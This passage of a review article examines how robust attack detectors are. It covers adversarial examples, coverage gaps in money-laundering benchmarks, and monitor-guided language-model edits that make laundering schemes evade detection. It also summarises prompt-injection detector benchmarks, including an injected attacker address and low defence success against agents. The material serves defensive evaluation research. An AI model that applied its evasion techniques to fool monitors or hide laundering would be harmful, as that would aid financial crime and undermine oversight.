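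A change of templates can raise or lower the score, but the adaptation gap cannot be negative as long as the adversary can use the fresh patterns. An adversary who chooses perfectly brings the score down to its minimum, and a minimum is never above an average.

### Why an actual search can do worse than fixed attacks

Nobody can compute the worst-case rate for a realistic detector, because there are too many possible attacks. Researchers instead search for strong attacks, by hand or with a program, and measure recall on the best ones they find. That recall is also only an upper bound on robustness. It can be higher than the recall on the fixed attacks, because the search may find only weak attacks.

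Athalye and colleagues describe an image classifier whose designers had searched for altered images that it would mislabel. It still labelled 80% of the images from that search correctly. Yet its accuracy fell to 67% on images altered to fool a different classifier. An attacker with full access to the first classifier could have used those images too, so the designers' search had missed attacks that worked. A better search by Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy to 30%.

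Carlini and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general check. An attacker with more information or a larger budget can do everything a weaker attacker can, so if the stronger attacker does worse, the search for attacks is flawed.

A search can also do worse than the fixed attacks because its rules exclude them. In a few results in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences succeeded less often than fixed ones because the search had to return something different from every attack it started from. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the fixed attacks among the candidates and counting the most successful attack for each job. Measured recall on adaptive attacks then cannot exceed recall on the fixed ones.

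If a search for attacks finds nothing, either the detector is robust or the search is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to tell these apart. The defended model is modified so that a successful attack certainly exists, and the original search is run on it. If the search misses the planted attack, its failure on the real model is little evidence of robustness. The searches in eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

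### How many patterns has the detector really faced?

Large benchmarks can make a score look far more certain than it is. Suppose a detector catches every laundering transaction in HI-Small, the smaller AMLworld set. If it misses a share p of all attacks, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the share it misses:

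p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 5,177, one for each laundering transaction, the bound is 0.06%, which would be superb. (A real test would use fewer, because some of the transactions go into training: 2,530 of them in the split that *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) describes.)

Transactions from the same template are not independent. A detector that recognises one fan-out from a template will probably recognise the next, so hundreds of fan-outs provide little more evidence than a few of how it would handle a different pattern. The sample size for that question should be the number of patterns.

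| What counts as one draw | n | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering transactions in HI-Small | 5,177 | 0.06% |
| Schemes built from the eight patterns in LI-Large | 2,228 | 0.13% |
| Suspicious typologies in SAML-D | 17 | 16% |
| Patterns in AMLworld | 8 | 31% |

If the schemes are independent of one another, a detector that caught all 2,228 would probably miss very few new schemes built from the same eight patterns with the same settings. It could still miss a large share of schemes built from other patterns.

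Eight is a cautious count, because laundering that fits none of the listed patterns may contain other independent patterns. Transactions that share a pattern may also differ enough for the detector to catch some and miss others. Survey statisticians correct for clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and r is the correlation between their outcomes.

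In HI-Small, 3,209 transactions follow a listed pattern, or about 401 per pattern. They count as only 8 independent cases if r is 1, but as about 78 if r is 0.1, which lowers the bound to roughly 4%. A perfect score gives no way to estimate r, because every outcome is the same.

Even the 31% bound doesn't hold against an adversary, because it assumes that future attacks come at random from the same source as the tested patterns, and an adversary doesn't choose attacks at random. The assumption is doubtful in any case, since experts listed the tested patterns because they already knew about them.

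A detector that misses 5% of patterns will catch 95% of the attacks of a launderer who picks a new pattern at random each time. A launderer who instead tries random patterns until one works will need 20 attempts on average, and can then keep using that pattern. The detector will catch none of these later attacks until somebody changes it. The 5% figure correctly describes the share of patterns missed, but it only affects how long the second launderer has to search.

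Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An adversary who looks for the failure deliberately may still find it.

### The precedent from image classification

Image-classifier researchers learned these lessons from repeated failures. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that people barely notice, yet a classifier mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten proposed detectors of such images, and none withstood an attacker who knew how the detector worked. All three gaps appear in their results.

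One detector had relied on an artefact of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always exactly zero, but the attacks tended to make them slightly positive. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between normal and altered images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images.

Another detector caught 99% of attacks made with two simple methods, but it did worse against a stronger method, even though that method took no account of the detector. The best version of the detector that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger attacks, and only by also flagging 28% of normal images.

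The gap between a detector's scores on fixed and adaptive attacks can be even larger. One detector caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade it, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images were only 10% larger on average.

Their first attempt on a different detector failed because the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. After they revised the method, 98% succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. The detector did make attacks harder, however. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change the images about five times as much as without it, though people still could not see the changes.

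Testing against adaptive attacks then became more common, but it did not solve the problem. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Seven of the defences only made successful attacks hard to find, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. Uesato and colleagues independently reached similar results, in one case cutting a defence's accuracy under attack from 75% to zero.

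*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by 2020, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. One common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one, so the supposedly adaptive attack was as fixed as a template.

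These studies show that a defence can score well in a published test, sometimes even one designed to be adaptive, and have almost no robustness. They do not show how large the adaptation gap is for laundering detectors. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the thirteen are not a random sample even of image defences. The attackers in these studies also mostly had full access to the model, which a launderer would rarely have.

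Athalye and colleagues could not break adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks generated against it as it trains. One such classifier still labelled 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on AI models that process images, reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

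Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer for a given image. The proof gives a lower bound on robustness, which testing against a list of attacks cannot do. However, the guaranteed size is usually so small that an attacker can exceed it with changes that people still cannot see.

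## Do detectors catch attack patterns they were not trained on?

Detectors usually catch fewer attacks, and sometimes far fewer, when the attacks follow a pattern they were not trained on. Researchers have to keep whole patterns out of training to measure this coverage gap, and the usual tests on money-laundering benchmarks do not do this.

### Three ways to split a benchmark

Suppose a generator produces 100 fan-outs and 100 cycles over ten weeks. Researchers could divide them in three ways:

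- A split by instance assigns schemes, accounts or transactions to the training and test data at random.
- A split by time puts, say, the first seven weeks in the training data and the last three in the test data.
- A template-level holdout trains the detector on the fan-outs and tests it on the cycles.

With either of the first two, the detector can learn from about 70 schemes of each kind before the test. Only the holdout shows how it handles a kind it was not trained on.

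Altman and colleagues split the AMLworld data by time. In *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*, Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025) instead assign 70% of the accounts in the same data to training and 30% to testing at random, because the data change so much over time. Neither split holds out any pattern. The random split is also more lenient, since members of the same laundering scheme can end up on both sides. In two of their three experiments with AMLGENTEX, Östman and colleagues train and test on the same network and hide only some of the labels.

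### Leaving out a family of network attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tests whether intrusion detectors catch families of attack that were left out of their training data. It uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of five days of network traffic, with six usable attack families, including port scans, password guessing and botnets. Zaro left out one family at a time, retrained each detector on normal traffic and the other five families, and set its threshold to flag 1% of normal traffic. The table shows each detector's recall on the left-out family, averaged over all six.

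| Detector | Known families, random split | Known families, split by time | Left-out family, random split | Left-out family, split by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| 1D-CNN (neural) | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| FT-Transformer (neural) | 99.9% | not run | 22.8% | not run |

Leaving an attack family out of training lowered scores by 24 to 77 percentage points, while splitting known attacks by time instead of at random lowered them by less than 4. The random forest and XGBoost both had perfect scores on known families but differed by 36 points on unfamiliar ones, so the usual test could not show which was better.

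These averages are rough because each family counts equally, although the cleaned data contain 171,634 denial-of-service flows and only 104 web attacks. Some families are also closely related. When Zaro left out denial-of-service attacks, which overload a server from one machine, the training data still included distributed ones, which do the same from many machines, and vice versa. *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry* (2022) requires left-out attacks to differ in tactics and technique from those in training. By that stricter standard, the averages may be too favourable.

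An earlier study, *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021), reached a more optimistic result. It also left out one class of attack at a time, and the detectors still caught most of the omitted classes. To find out why some got through, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to be shifted to turn it into another. The detectors tended to miss classes whose features were far from those of the training attacks. A class left out of training can therefore still closely resemble the attacks the detector was trained on.

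Slightly altered versions of known attacks are a poor substitute for new ones. Zaro originally planned to use altered versions as the main test, and the left-out families only to check that the altered versions behaved like new attacks. The altered versions failed that check. Even when a program searched for the alterations most likely to evade each detector, recall stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%.

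Recall was higher on attacks optimised for evasion than on unoptimised attacks because the program could only make limited changes to known attacks, such as roughly doubling a typical feature, and could not switch to another family. A detector can catch almost all attacks close to those it was trained on and still miss attacks that look quite different.

Zaro tested two detectors that were trained only on normal traffic and flagged whatever looked unusual, but they did not close the gap either.

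### Simulated launderers who change patterns

Whole-pattern holdouts seem to be rarer in laundering research, but Östman and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. Their simulation has 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, and 1,850 of the accounts are involved in laundering. It runs for 112 time steps, or 16 weeks. Until step 56, the launderers use fan-in, fan-out and bipartite patterns. After that they switch to stack, scatter-gather and gather-scatter.

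Östman and colleagues trained the detectors on steps 1 to 56, then tested them on windows of the same length that started progressively later. They scored each detector by its average precision at recall levels above 60%, because a bank needs to catch most laundering.

As the test window moved later, performance fell, recovered when about half the window still overlapped with the training period, and then fell again. It recovered because the new patterns start with shapes found in the old ones. Scatter-gather schemes start with a fan-out, and gather-scatter schemes with a fan-in. The simulator finishes each layer of payments before starting the next, so these familiar shapes appear first.

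At 50% overlap, the window covers steps 29 to 84. By then the new schemes have produced many fan-ins and fan-outs that the detectors can recognise. In later windows the second halves of the schemes dominate, and the accounts look less like those in the training data.

This explanation is plausible, but the curve does not isolate the coverage gap. With full overlap, the test covers the same weeks as the training data, so part of the first fall may come from losing familiar transactions rather than from new patterns. The new patterns also involve many more transactions than the old ones. If they involve more accounts too, average precision could rise simply because launderers are more common. Repeating the experiment without changing the patterns would help separate these effects.

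The experiment also shows that the choice of held-out pattern matters. If researchers left out fan-outs but trained the detector on scatter-gather schemes, it would still see a fan-out at the start of every scheme.

### What the 98% target means

Östman and colleagues also had to decide how hard the simulated laundering should be to detect. Real launderers' habits are mostly unknown, so the researchers used a search program to choose settings such as the size of payments and how often an account joins a second scheme. For each candidate setting, the program trained a decision tree on the simulated data and compared its "false positive rate" with a target of 98%. The researchers took this target from published figures of 90% to 98% for the rule-based systems that banks use.

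The 98% is probably the share of alerts that are false, since a detector that flagged 98% of honest accounts would be useless. Only 1.85% of the accounts launder money, so alerts raised at random would be false 98.15% of the time. If so, the program was searching for data on which a decision tree barely beats guessing.

With 60% of the labels, the better graph-based detectors reached an average precision of about 0.15 at high recall, roughly eight times what guessing would give.

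The search also aimed to make the tree rely on all its features about equally, which should reduce the risk that a single artefact reveals the laundering. But matching the banks' false-alarm figure only makes the task about as hard as theirs, and it may be hard for different reasons. The settings, though not the patterns, are also partly tuned against a detector, so a low score on these data reflects more than unfamiliar patterns.

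### Detectors built for one pattern

Some laundering detectors are designed to catch only certain patterns. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a review of the field, finds that most methods address only a small part of the problem. It suggests that banks may do better with several models in parallel, each built to detect different patterns.

GARG-AML shows what such a specialised method can miss. It looks for smurfing, in which a launderer splits a large sum among several helpers (smurfs), who pass it on to one destination. In its simplest form, the score for an account compares three densities, each the share of possible links that actually exist:

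score = density of links between the account's partners and its partners' partners − weighted average of the densities within each of those two groups

Suppose A pays three smurfs, who all pay E. All three possible links between the smurfs and E exist, and the smurfs do not pay one another, so A scores 1, the maximum. Now suppose each smurf instead pays a different helper, and the three helpers pay E. E is now too far from A to count, and only three of the nine possible links between the smurfs and the helpers exist, so A's score falls to 1/3.

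An honest customer with three partners, each of whom deals with one other person, would get the same score of 1/3. The launderer could have added that extra layer without knowing anything about the detector. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues also developed a version that accounts for the direction of payments, and they feed the scores into decision trees along with other features, which may catch some of these cases.

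Training a neural network on a new attack pattern can help it catch that pattern but make it worse at recognising those it learned before. Deprez and colleagues warn of this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in their review of continual learning. Launderers could exploit it by rotating among tactics. Retraining on all the data, old and new, would avoid the problem, but banks have limited computing budgets and may not be allowed to keep old data indefinitely.

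### What random details can add

Keeping the same templates and varying their details more takes less work. Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues tested this approach in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (2024). A reverse shell is a command that makes a compromised computer connect to the attacker and accept orders. Attackers can write one in many ways using ordinary administrative tools, so it is hard to tell apart from legitimate work.

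Trizna and colleagues wrote templates with blanks for details such as addresses and file names. They filled the blanks at random, partly with values from real commands on a company network of about 50,000 machines. They used a template-level holdout, with 70% of the templates for training and 30% for testing.

| Training attacks | Recall at one false alarm per 100,000 normal commands |
|---|---|
| One standard version of each template | 7.12% |
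| The same versions, repeated to balance the data | 7.75% |
| Many versions with random details | 99.94% |

All three rows are for the same type of detector, built from decision trees. Repeating the standard versions hardly helped, so the gain came from variety rather than the number of examples. Random details can evidently help a detector recognise templates it has never seen.

However, the held-out templates were fairly similar to the others. All the templates did the same job, and the same process filled in their blanks. The detector's strongest clue was the full stop, which separates the parts of a network address. This clue is sensible because most reverse shells need an address, but it may have let the detector recognise new templates from the values filled into their blanks.

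Trizna and colleagues then rewrote the test commands in ways the templates did not include, such as changing how addresses and program names were written. They assumed an attacker who never sees the detector's output, so this was still a test of coverage. At full strength, the rewrites cut recall to zero for the decision-tree detector and one of the neural networks. Detectors also trained on altered commands still performed well, though the researchers accept that other rewrites might evade them.

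Filling templates with random values stops a detector from memorising particular values, but it cannot expose the detector to a form of attack that no template contains. In money laundering, for example, changing the amounts and dates in a fan-out pattern does not turn it into a cycle.

### New vocabulary in prompt injection

A detector can also fail when a familiar kind of attack appears in an unfamiliar setting. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 35,000 texts, keeping all paraphrases of an original text on the same side of the train/test split. This is stricter than splitting by instance, but it is not a template-level holdout, because all six of its attack strategies appear in both the training and test data.

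On the ordinary test set, the best detector trained in the study had an F1 of 0.997 on template-derived texts and 0.983 on texts from real sources, so the synthetic examples made it look slightly better than it did on real texts.

Shire and Kim then moved the attacks into the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and computer code. DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained as a detector, still caught at least 99% of attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% in code. A much simpler detector based on counts of words and word pairs caught 91.6% of the code attacks, so they were still detectable.

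High recall in a new setting can also be misleading. In the legal domain, both detectors caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged about 25% of harmless texts, though DistilBERT's figure varied a lot between training runs. A coverage gap is hard to interpret if the false-alarm rate changes at the same time.

The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught 97% to 99% of attacks disguised by replacing some letters with digits or lookalike characters. But the training data included the same kinds of disguise, so this result doesn't show whether the detectors would catch new kinds.

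### Nine new families of prompt injection

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, built Emerging, a benchmark of 200 new attacks. In one example, a file lists a real security contact, but a later status field gives an address that the attacker controls. The attacks belong to nine families and also come from templates, ten in all. Each attack has its own target, so a defence cannot pass by memorising one address.

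Liang and colleagues tested six fixed defences, including keyword rules, a trained classifier and a language model acting as judge. They measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The last row of the table shows CAITLYN, their own system, which writes new detection rules after it misses an attack.

| Attack success rate on Emerging | OpenClaw agent | Codex agent | Hermes agent |
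|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.5% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Six fixed defences (range) | 72.5–80.0% | 74.5–79.0% | 75.5–78.5% |
| CAITLYN after learning | 38.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |

The fixed defences made almost no difference. Two of the nine attack families, 40 attacks in total, never succeeded even without a defence, so the attack success rate could not exceed 80%. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark, the language-model judge had stopped every attack against the same three agents.

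The contrast exaggerates the coverage gap, because the new attacks were also much harder for the agents themselves to resist. Without any defence, the AgentDojo attacks succeeded only 7% to 14% of the time. Liang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that fixed defences fail. They define an emerging attack partly as one that their initial detection rules do not match, so their choice of attacks depended partly on the detector.

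A separate test measured detection alone, which is closer to the recall used elsewhere. Before learning anything new, CAITLYN had caught 64% to 100% of the attacks on four older benchmarks. It caught 16 of 100 attacks from Emerging. The results for each family imply that nine of those 16 belonged to a family whose attacks never succeed. It caught 7 of 80 attacks from the seven families whose attacks do succeed.

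CAITLYN then learned from other examples of the nine families, one family at a time, and its detections rose from 16 to 30. All 14 extra detections came from two families, in which it now caught every attack. Ten of the 14 were in the second family whose attacks never succeed, so the new rules caught only four more attacks of a kind that could do harm.

A different set of rules cut attack success to about 39%, and its effect was just as uneven. Success fell to between 0% and 4% for three attack families but stayed at 83% or higher for the other four that work. Half of the 200 attacks in that test were the ones CAITLYN had learned from, so the 39% figure partly reflects attacks it had already seen.

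## How are adaptive attacks synthesised, and what did they do to laundering detectors?

In the simulation by Östman and colleagues, the launderers changed patterns halfway through, regardless of what the detectors were catching. An adaptive attacker also needs feedback, which Chen and colleagues provide in TransXion, the benchmark they built as an alternative to template-based data. A language model edits laundering schemes, a detector called the monitor scores the results, and training rewards the language model for edits that lower the score. Researchers may use a different detector for the final test.

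Chen and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on templates and for including almost no information about customers. A detector can't flag a payment as unusual for a customer if its only information about the account is a number. TransXion changes both the customers and the laundering, so its overall scores are hard to interpret. A smaller experiment that changes only the laundering in AMLworld is more informative.

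### Simulated customers

TransXion covers a simulated year with 47,526 accounts. The program gives each account holder a profile that shapes their payments. A person's profile includes demographic details, typical payment amounts, and how often and at what times of day they pay. A merchant's profile includes the type and size of the business.

The program then works through the year hour by hour. It picks the payers, favouring people whose profiles make them active, and then picks whom they pay. Nearby accounts, recent partners and popular merchants are more likely to be chosen, but a new partner is always possible. After each hour, the program updates its record of who has paid whom, so accounts develop regular payment patterns. In Chen and colleagues' published code, a language model sets only broad conditions, such as a holiday rush or the mix of payment methods in a region, and fixed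 rules generate the individual payments.

### Editing a laundering scheme

The laundering in TransXion starts from what Chen and colleagues call real illicit subgraphs, which are groups of accounts and payments already labelled as laundering. Some of the work took place at UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and they withhold details that could identify cases. They do not say where the subgraphs came from, so it is unclear whether the schemes came from real customers. If they came from another simulator, TransXion's laundering would be an edited version of that simulator's templates.

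A language model makes the edits. It can insert intermediate accounts, merge similar accounts, split an account's payments among several others, or adjust amounts and times. After each edit, the program checks that the accounts exist, that no amount is negative and that the order of payments is still possible. The published code also limits the number of edits and undoes any that fail its checks.

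A few edits can be combined in many ways. If 20 edits were possible at each step, there would be 3.2 million sequences of five. The editor therefore uses the monitor to find the sequences that evade detection.

### How the monitor guides the edits

The monitor analyses the network before and after each edit. Chen and colleagues combine three measures of how well it detects the laundering into one score:

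S = w₁ × F1 + w₂ × AUC + w₃ × AP

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are zero or positive. The reward for an edit is then:

reward = validity term + λ × (S before the edit − S after the edit)

The validity term penalises edits that the program cannot carry out, and λ sets how much evasion counts.

Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and λ is 10. Before the edit, the monitor has an F1 of 0.60, an AUC of 0.95 and an AP of 0.50, so S is 0.24 + 0.19 + 0.20 = 0.63. After the editor inserts an intermediate account, F1 falls to 0.55 and AP to 0.40, while AUC stays the same, so S is 0.22 + 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.57. If the validity term is zero for a valid edit, the reward is 10 × (0.63 − 0.57) = 0.6. An edit that raised S would earn a negative reward.

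The rewards for a sequence of valid edits add up to λ times the total fall in S, because each edit starts from the score left by the previous one. The editor can therefore make an edit that raises S, as long as later edits lower it by more.

Training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct examples. The editor produces K different sequences of edits for the same scheme, and the program compares their total rewards. If J is the total for one sequence, μ the mean of the group and σ its standard deviation, the advantage of that sequence is:

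A = (J − μ) / (σ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The table continues the example with four sequences that all start from a score of 0.63.

| Sequence | S after the last edit | Total reward J | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 0.65 | −0.2 | −1.34 |

The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.447. Training makes the editor more likely to produce sequences like the first two and less likely to produce ones like the others. Sequence 3 made the laundering harder to detect, but it has a negative advantage because the group did better on average. Conversely, if all four sequences had helped the monitor, the one that helped it least would still have had a positive advantage.

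The training changes only about 0.07% of the language model's parameters. Chen and colleagues do not give the weights they used for their published results. In their code, the default weight is 10 for evading detection and 0.1 for the edit budget. The code also includes a bonus that is missing from the paper's formula.

The editor learns only from the monitor's scores, so it doesn't need access to the monitor's internals. By contrast, the attacker in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) has access to all the detector's parameters and uses them to choose which payments to reroute.

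The reward also differs from a launderer's goal. S measures how well the monitor separates laundering from normal activity, so an edit can be rewarded for making honest payments look more suspicious. That would lower precision, but it would not hide the launderer.

### Fitting the schemes into normal activity

The program then has to insert the edited schemes among the normal payments without leaving obvious signs, such as the extra links that an injected clique adds.

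Chen and colleagues' program accepts a scheme only if it meets three conditions. The scheme must keep all its links between senders and receivers, each role must go to an account whose usual activity fits the role, and there must be a suitable period in which all the payments can happen in the right order. Matching roles to accounts in this way should reduce marks like the extra links, since a busy role goes to a busy account.

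Whether it reduces them enough is unknown. Chen and colleagues show that the daily payment networks have realistic overall properties. On an average day, for example, 89% of accounts belong to one connected network, compared with 38% in AMLworld and under 0.1% in SAML-D. But only one transaction in 653 is laundering, so the overall figures would look much the same even if every laundering scheme had an obvious distinguishing feature. Ranking accounts or payments by a simple quantity, as Huang and colleagues did with DegNorm, would be a better test.

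TransXion's published attacks are also static. The editor adapted them to the monitor used by Chen and colleagues, and they do not change when someone tests a new detector. A new detector can also learn from the training data what the editor's attacks have in common. Researchers cannot easily hold out a whole type of scheme, because the data only label each transaction as laundering or normal.

### Scores on four benchmarks

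Chen and colleagues compared detectors on AMLSim, SAML-D, AMLworld and TransXion. They split each benchmark by time in the same proportions as Altman and colleagues. They gave the detectors no customer profiles because several of the benchmarks have none.

Five of the detectors were graph neural networks, including Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA, which Egressy, von Niederhäusern and colleagues designed for payment networks in *Provably Powerful Graph Neural Networks for Directed Multigraphs* (2023). These two combine information from both the payers and the payees of each account, and can tell whether several payments came from one partner or from several. XGBoost, by contrast, used only the details of each payment.

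| Benchmark | Multi-PNA AUC | Multi-PNA AP | Multi-PNA F1 | XGBoost AUC | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 0.949 | 0.638 | 0.697 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| SAML-D | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.187 |
| AMLworld | 0.983 | 0.631 | 0.628 | 0.963 | 0.405 |
| TransXion | 0.968 | 0.351 | 0.487 | 0.787 | 0.238 |

All five graph networks had their lowest AP and F1 on TransXion. For Multi-PNA, AP fell from 0.99 on SAML-D to 0.63 on AMLworld and 0.35 on TransXion, while AUC stayed at about 0.97 or higher.

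The two measures differ because AUC counts all the normal transactions that rank above laundering, even far down the list. In TransXion's test set of about 606,000 transactions, an AUC of 0.968 means that a laundering transaction has, on average, about 19,000 normal ones ranked above it. For HI-Small, the AMLworld score gives about 18,000. The two benchmarks look almost equally hard by this measure, but the average depends heavily on the laundering that the detector ranks lowest, which no investigator would reach.

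AP depends much more on the top of the list. On TransXion, Multi-PNA still ranked most laundering above most normal activity, but it put far more honest payments near the top than it did on AMLworld. Chen and colleagues attribute this to laundering that looks plausible in context, but more odd-looking honest payments would have the same effect.

Laundering is more common in TransXion than in SAML-D or HI-Small, which should, if anything, raise AP, so the rarity of laundering does not explain the fall in AP. But the benchmarks also differ in their accounts, normal payments and the schemes they started from, so this comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the adaptive edits.

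Which detector performs better also depends on the benchmark. XGBoost had a higher F1 than all five graph networks on AMLSim but did far worse than any of them on SAML-D. Its F1 was also lower on SAML-D than on TransXion, so TransXion is not the hardest benchmark for every detector by every measure.

The results for LightGBM, the other tree-based detector, look faulty. Its AUC was 0.491 on AMLSim and 0.413 on TransXion, both worse than guessing, although the very similar XGBoost had 0.993 on AMLSim. When Altman and colleagues gave both detectors features describing the network around each payment, the two had almost the same F1 scores on HI-Small (62.9% and 63.2%). LightGBM's low scores may therefore come from its settings more than from the data.

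Chen and colleagues also found that adding customer profiles raised the AP of all four graph networks they tested on TransXion, by 0.014 to 0.049, with the best reaching 0.375. Withholding the profiles therefore made TransXion somewhat harder, but this explains only a small part of the gap with AMLworld. LightGBM's AUC rose by 0.295, though much of that gain may have come from correcting a poor baseline.

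### Editing only the laundering in AMLworld

To isolate the effect of the edits, Chen and colleagues ran their editor on AMLworld and kept the underlying network fixed. They chose another team's benchmark so that TransXion's background data could not explain the result. One version contains edits by a language model trained without a monitor, and another contains edits by a model trained with one. The last row of the table comes from a separate test with a tree-based detector as the monitor.

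| Version of AMLworld | Multi-GIN AP | Multi-GIN F1 | XGBoost AP | XGBoost F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.376 | 0.405 |
| Unguided edits | 0.538 | 0.574 | 0.401 | 0.457 |
| Monitor-guided edits | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.328 | 0.385 |
| Edits guided by a tree-based monitor | 0.430 | 0.481 | Not reported | Not reported |

The scores on the original data are in line with other work. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 0.385 for XGBoost and 0.649 for its best graph network on HI-Small. A simpler graph network of similar depth and capacity reached 0.342. The choice of network can therefore change AP on unedited data by more than any of these edits did.

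Compared with the original data, unguided edits, made without feedback, lowered Multi-GIN's AP by 0.100 but raised XGBoost's by 0.025. These edits drew on a language model's general knowledge of what looks suspicious, so they were not random. That knowledge was evidently not enough to make the laundering harder for both detectors to catch.

XGBoost may have improved because it did not use the shape of a scheme. Inserting an intermediate account can change a fan-out so much that a graph network no longer recognises it, but it only gives XGBoost another payment to classify, perhaps one with an unusual amount or time. Extra laundering payments would also make laundering less rare, which tends to raise AP. Chen and colleagues do not report how many laundering transactions each version contains, so the size of this effect is unknown.

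Comparing the guided and unguided edits is meant to show what the monitor's feedback adds. For Multi-GIN, the feedback lowered AP by a further 0.026, about a fifth of the total fall from the original, but it accounts for just over half of the fall in F1. For XGBoost, AP rose with unguided edits and fell with guided ones, a difference of 0.073. Chen and colleagues conclude that guidance is needed to make the data harder for different kinds of detector, which the XGBoost result supports better than the Multi-GIN result does.

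Even this comparison may not fully isolate the effect of feedback. The guided editor might have made more or larger edits than the unguided one, which would explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues do not report how many edits each made.

The edits may have reduced detection of patterned laundering more than the averages suggest. Egressy and colleagues found that graph networks caught most of the AMLworld laundering transactions that belonged to a pattern, but that isolated ones were very hard to find. Editing a scheme would mostly affect the patterned transactions. The detector was likely to miss the isolated ones anyway, so including them makes any fall in the overall score smaller.

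An even more direct test of reliance on templates, which Chen and colleagues did not run, would use XGBoost with the network features from Altman and colleagues. These features include cycles and scatter-gather patterns, and Egressy and colleagues note that they match the simulator's laundering patterns perfectly. With these features, XGBoost scored an F1 of 63% on HI-Small, compared with 40% for the version without them that Chen and colleagues ran on AMLworld. If the high score comes from recognising templates, edits that break up the patterns should remove much of the advantage.

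### Guidance from a different kind of detector

A launderer usually can't test payments on a bank's own detector, but might train a substitute and practise on that. The last row of the table shows that edits can transfer between different kinds of model. The monitor was built from decision trees, yet the AP of the detector under test, Multi-GIN, fell from 0.638 to 0.430, so the edits did more than exploit a quirk of the monitor.

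They also did more damage than the other guided edits, which left Multi-GIN with an AP of 0.512. Chen and colleagues imply, but don't state, that a graph network guided those other edits. If so, edits guided by a detector similar to Multi-GIN worked less well than edits guided by a different kind. An attacker using a detector closer to the target should be able to do at least as well, so the search using the similar detector probably missed stronger edits. In that case, neither figure should be taken as Multi-GIN's score against the best possible attack.

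Scoring XGBoost on the edits from the tree-based monitor would help explain the result. If XGBoost also did much worse, the tree-based monitor probably led the editor to stronger attacks. If not, the edits may simply have disrupted the shapes that Multi-GIN relies on.

### Retraining and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the detectors on each edited version of AMLworld. They probably did, because they treat the versions as separate datasets, and elsewhere in the paper they train and test on each dataset. If so, the falls in performance show how much harder edited laundering is to recognise, even for detectors trained on it. A bank's detector without that training might do worse.

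If the detectors were not retrained, the falls occur both because the laundering is harder to recognise and because it is unfamiliar. That would be closer to the adaptation gap, which assumes a fixed detector. The increase for XGBoost would also need a different explanation, because the detector could not have learned regularities in the unguided edits. The edits would have to have made the laundering look more like what XGBoost already flagged.

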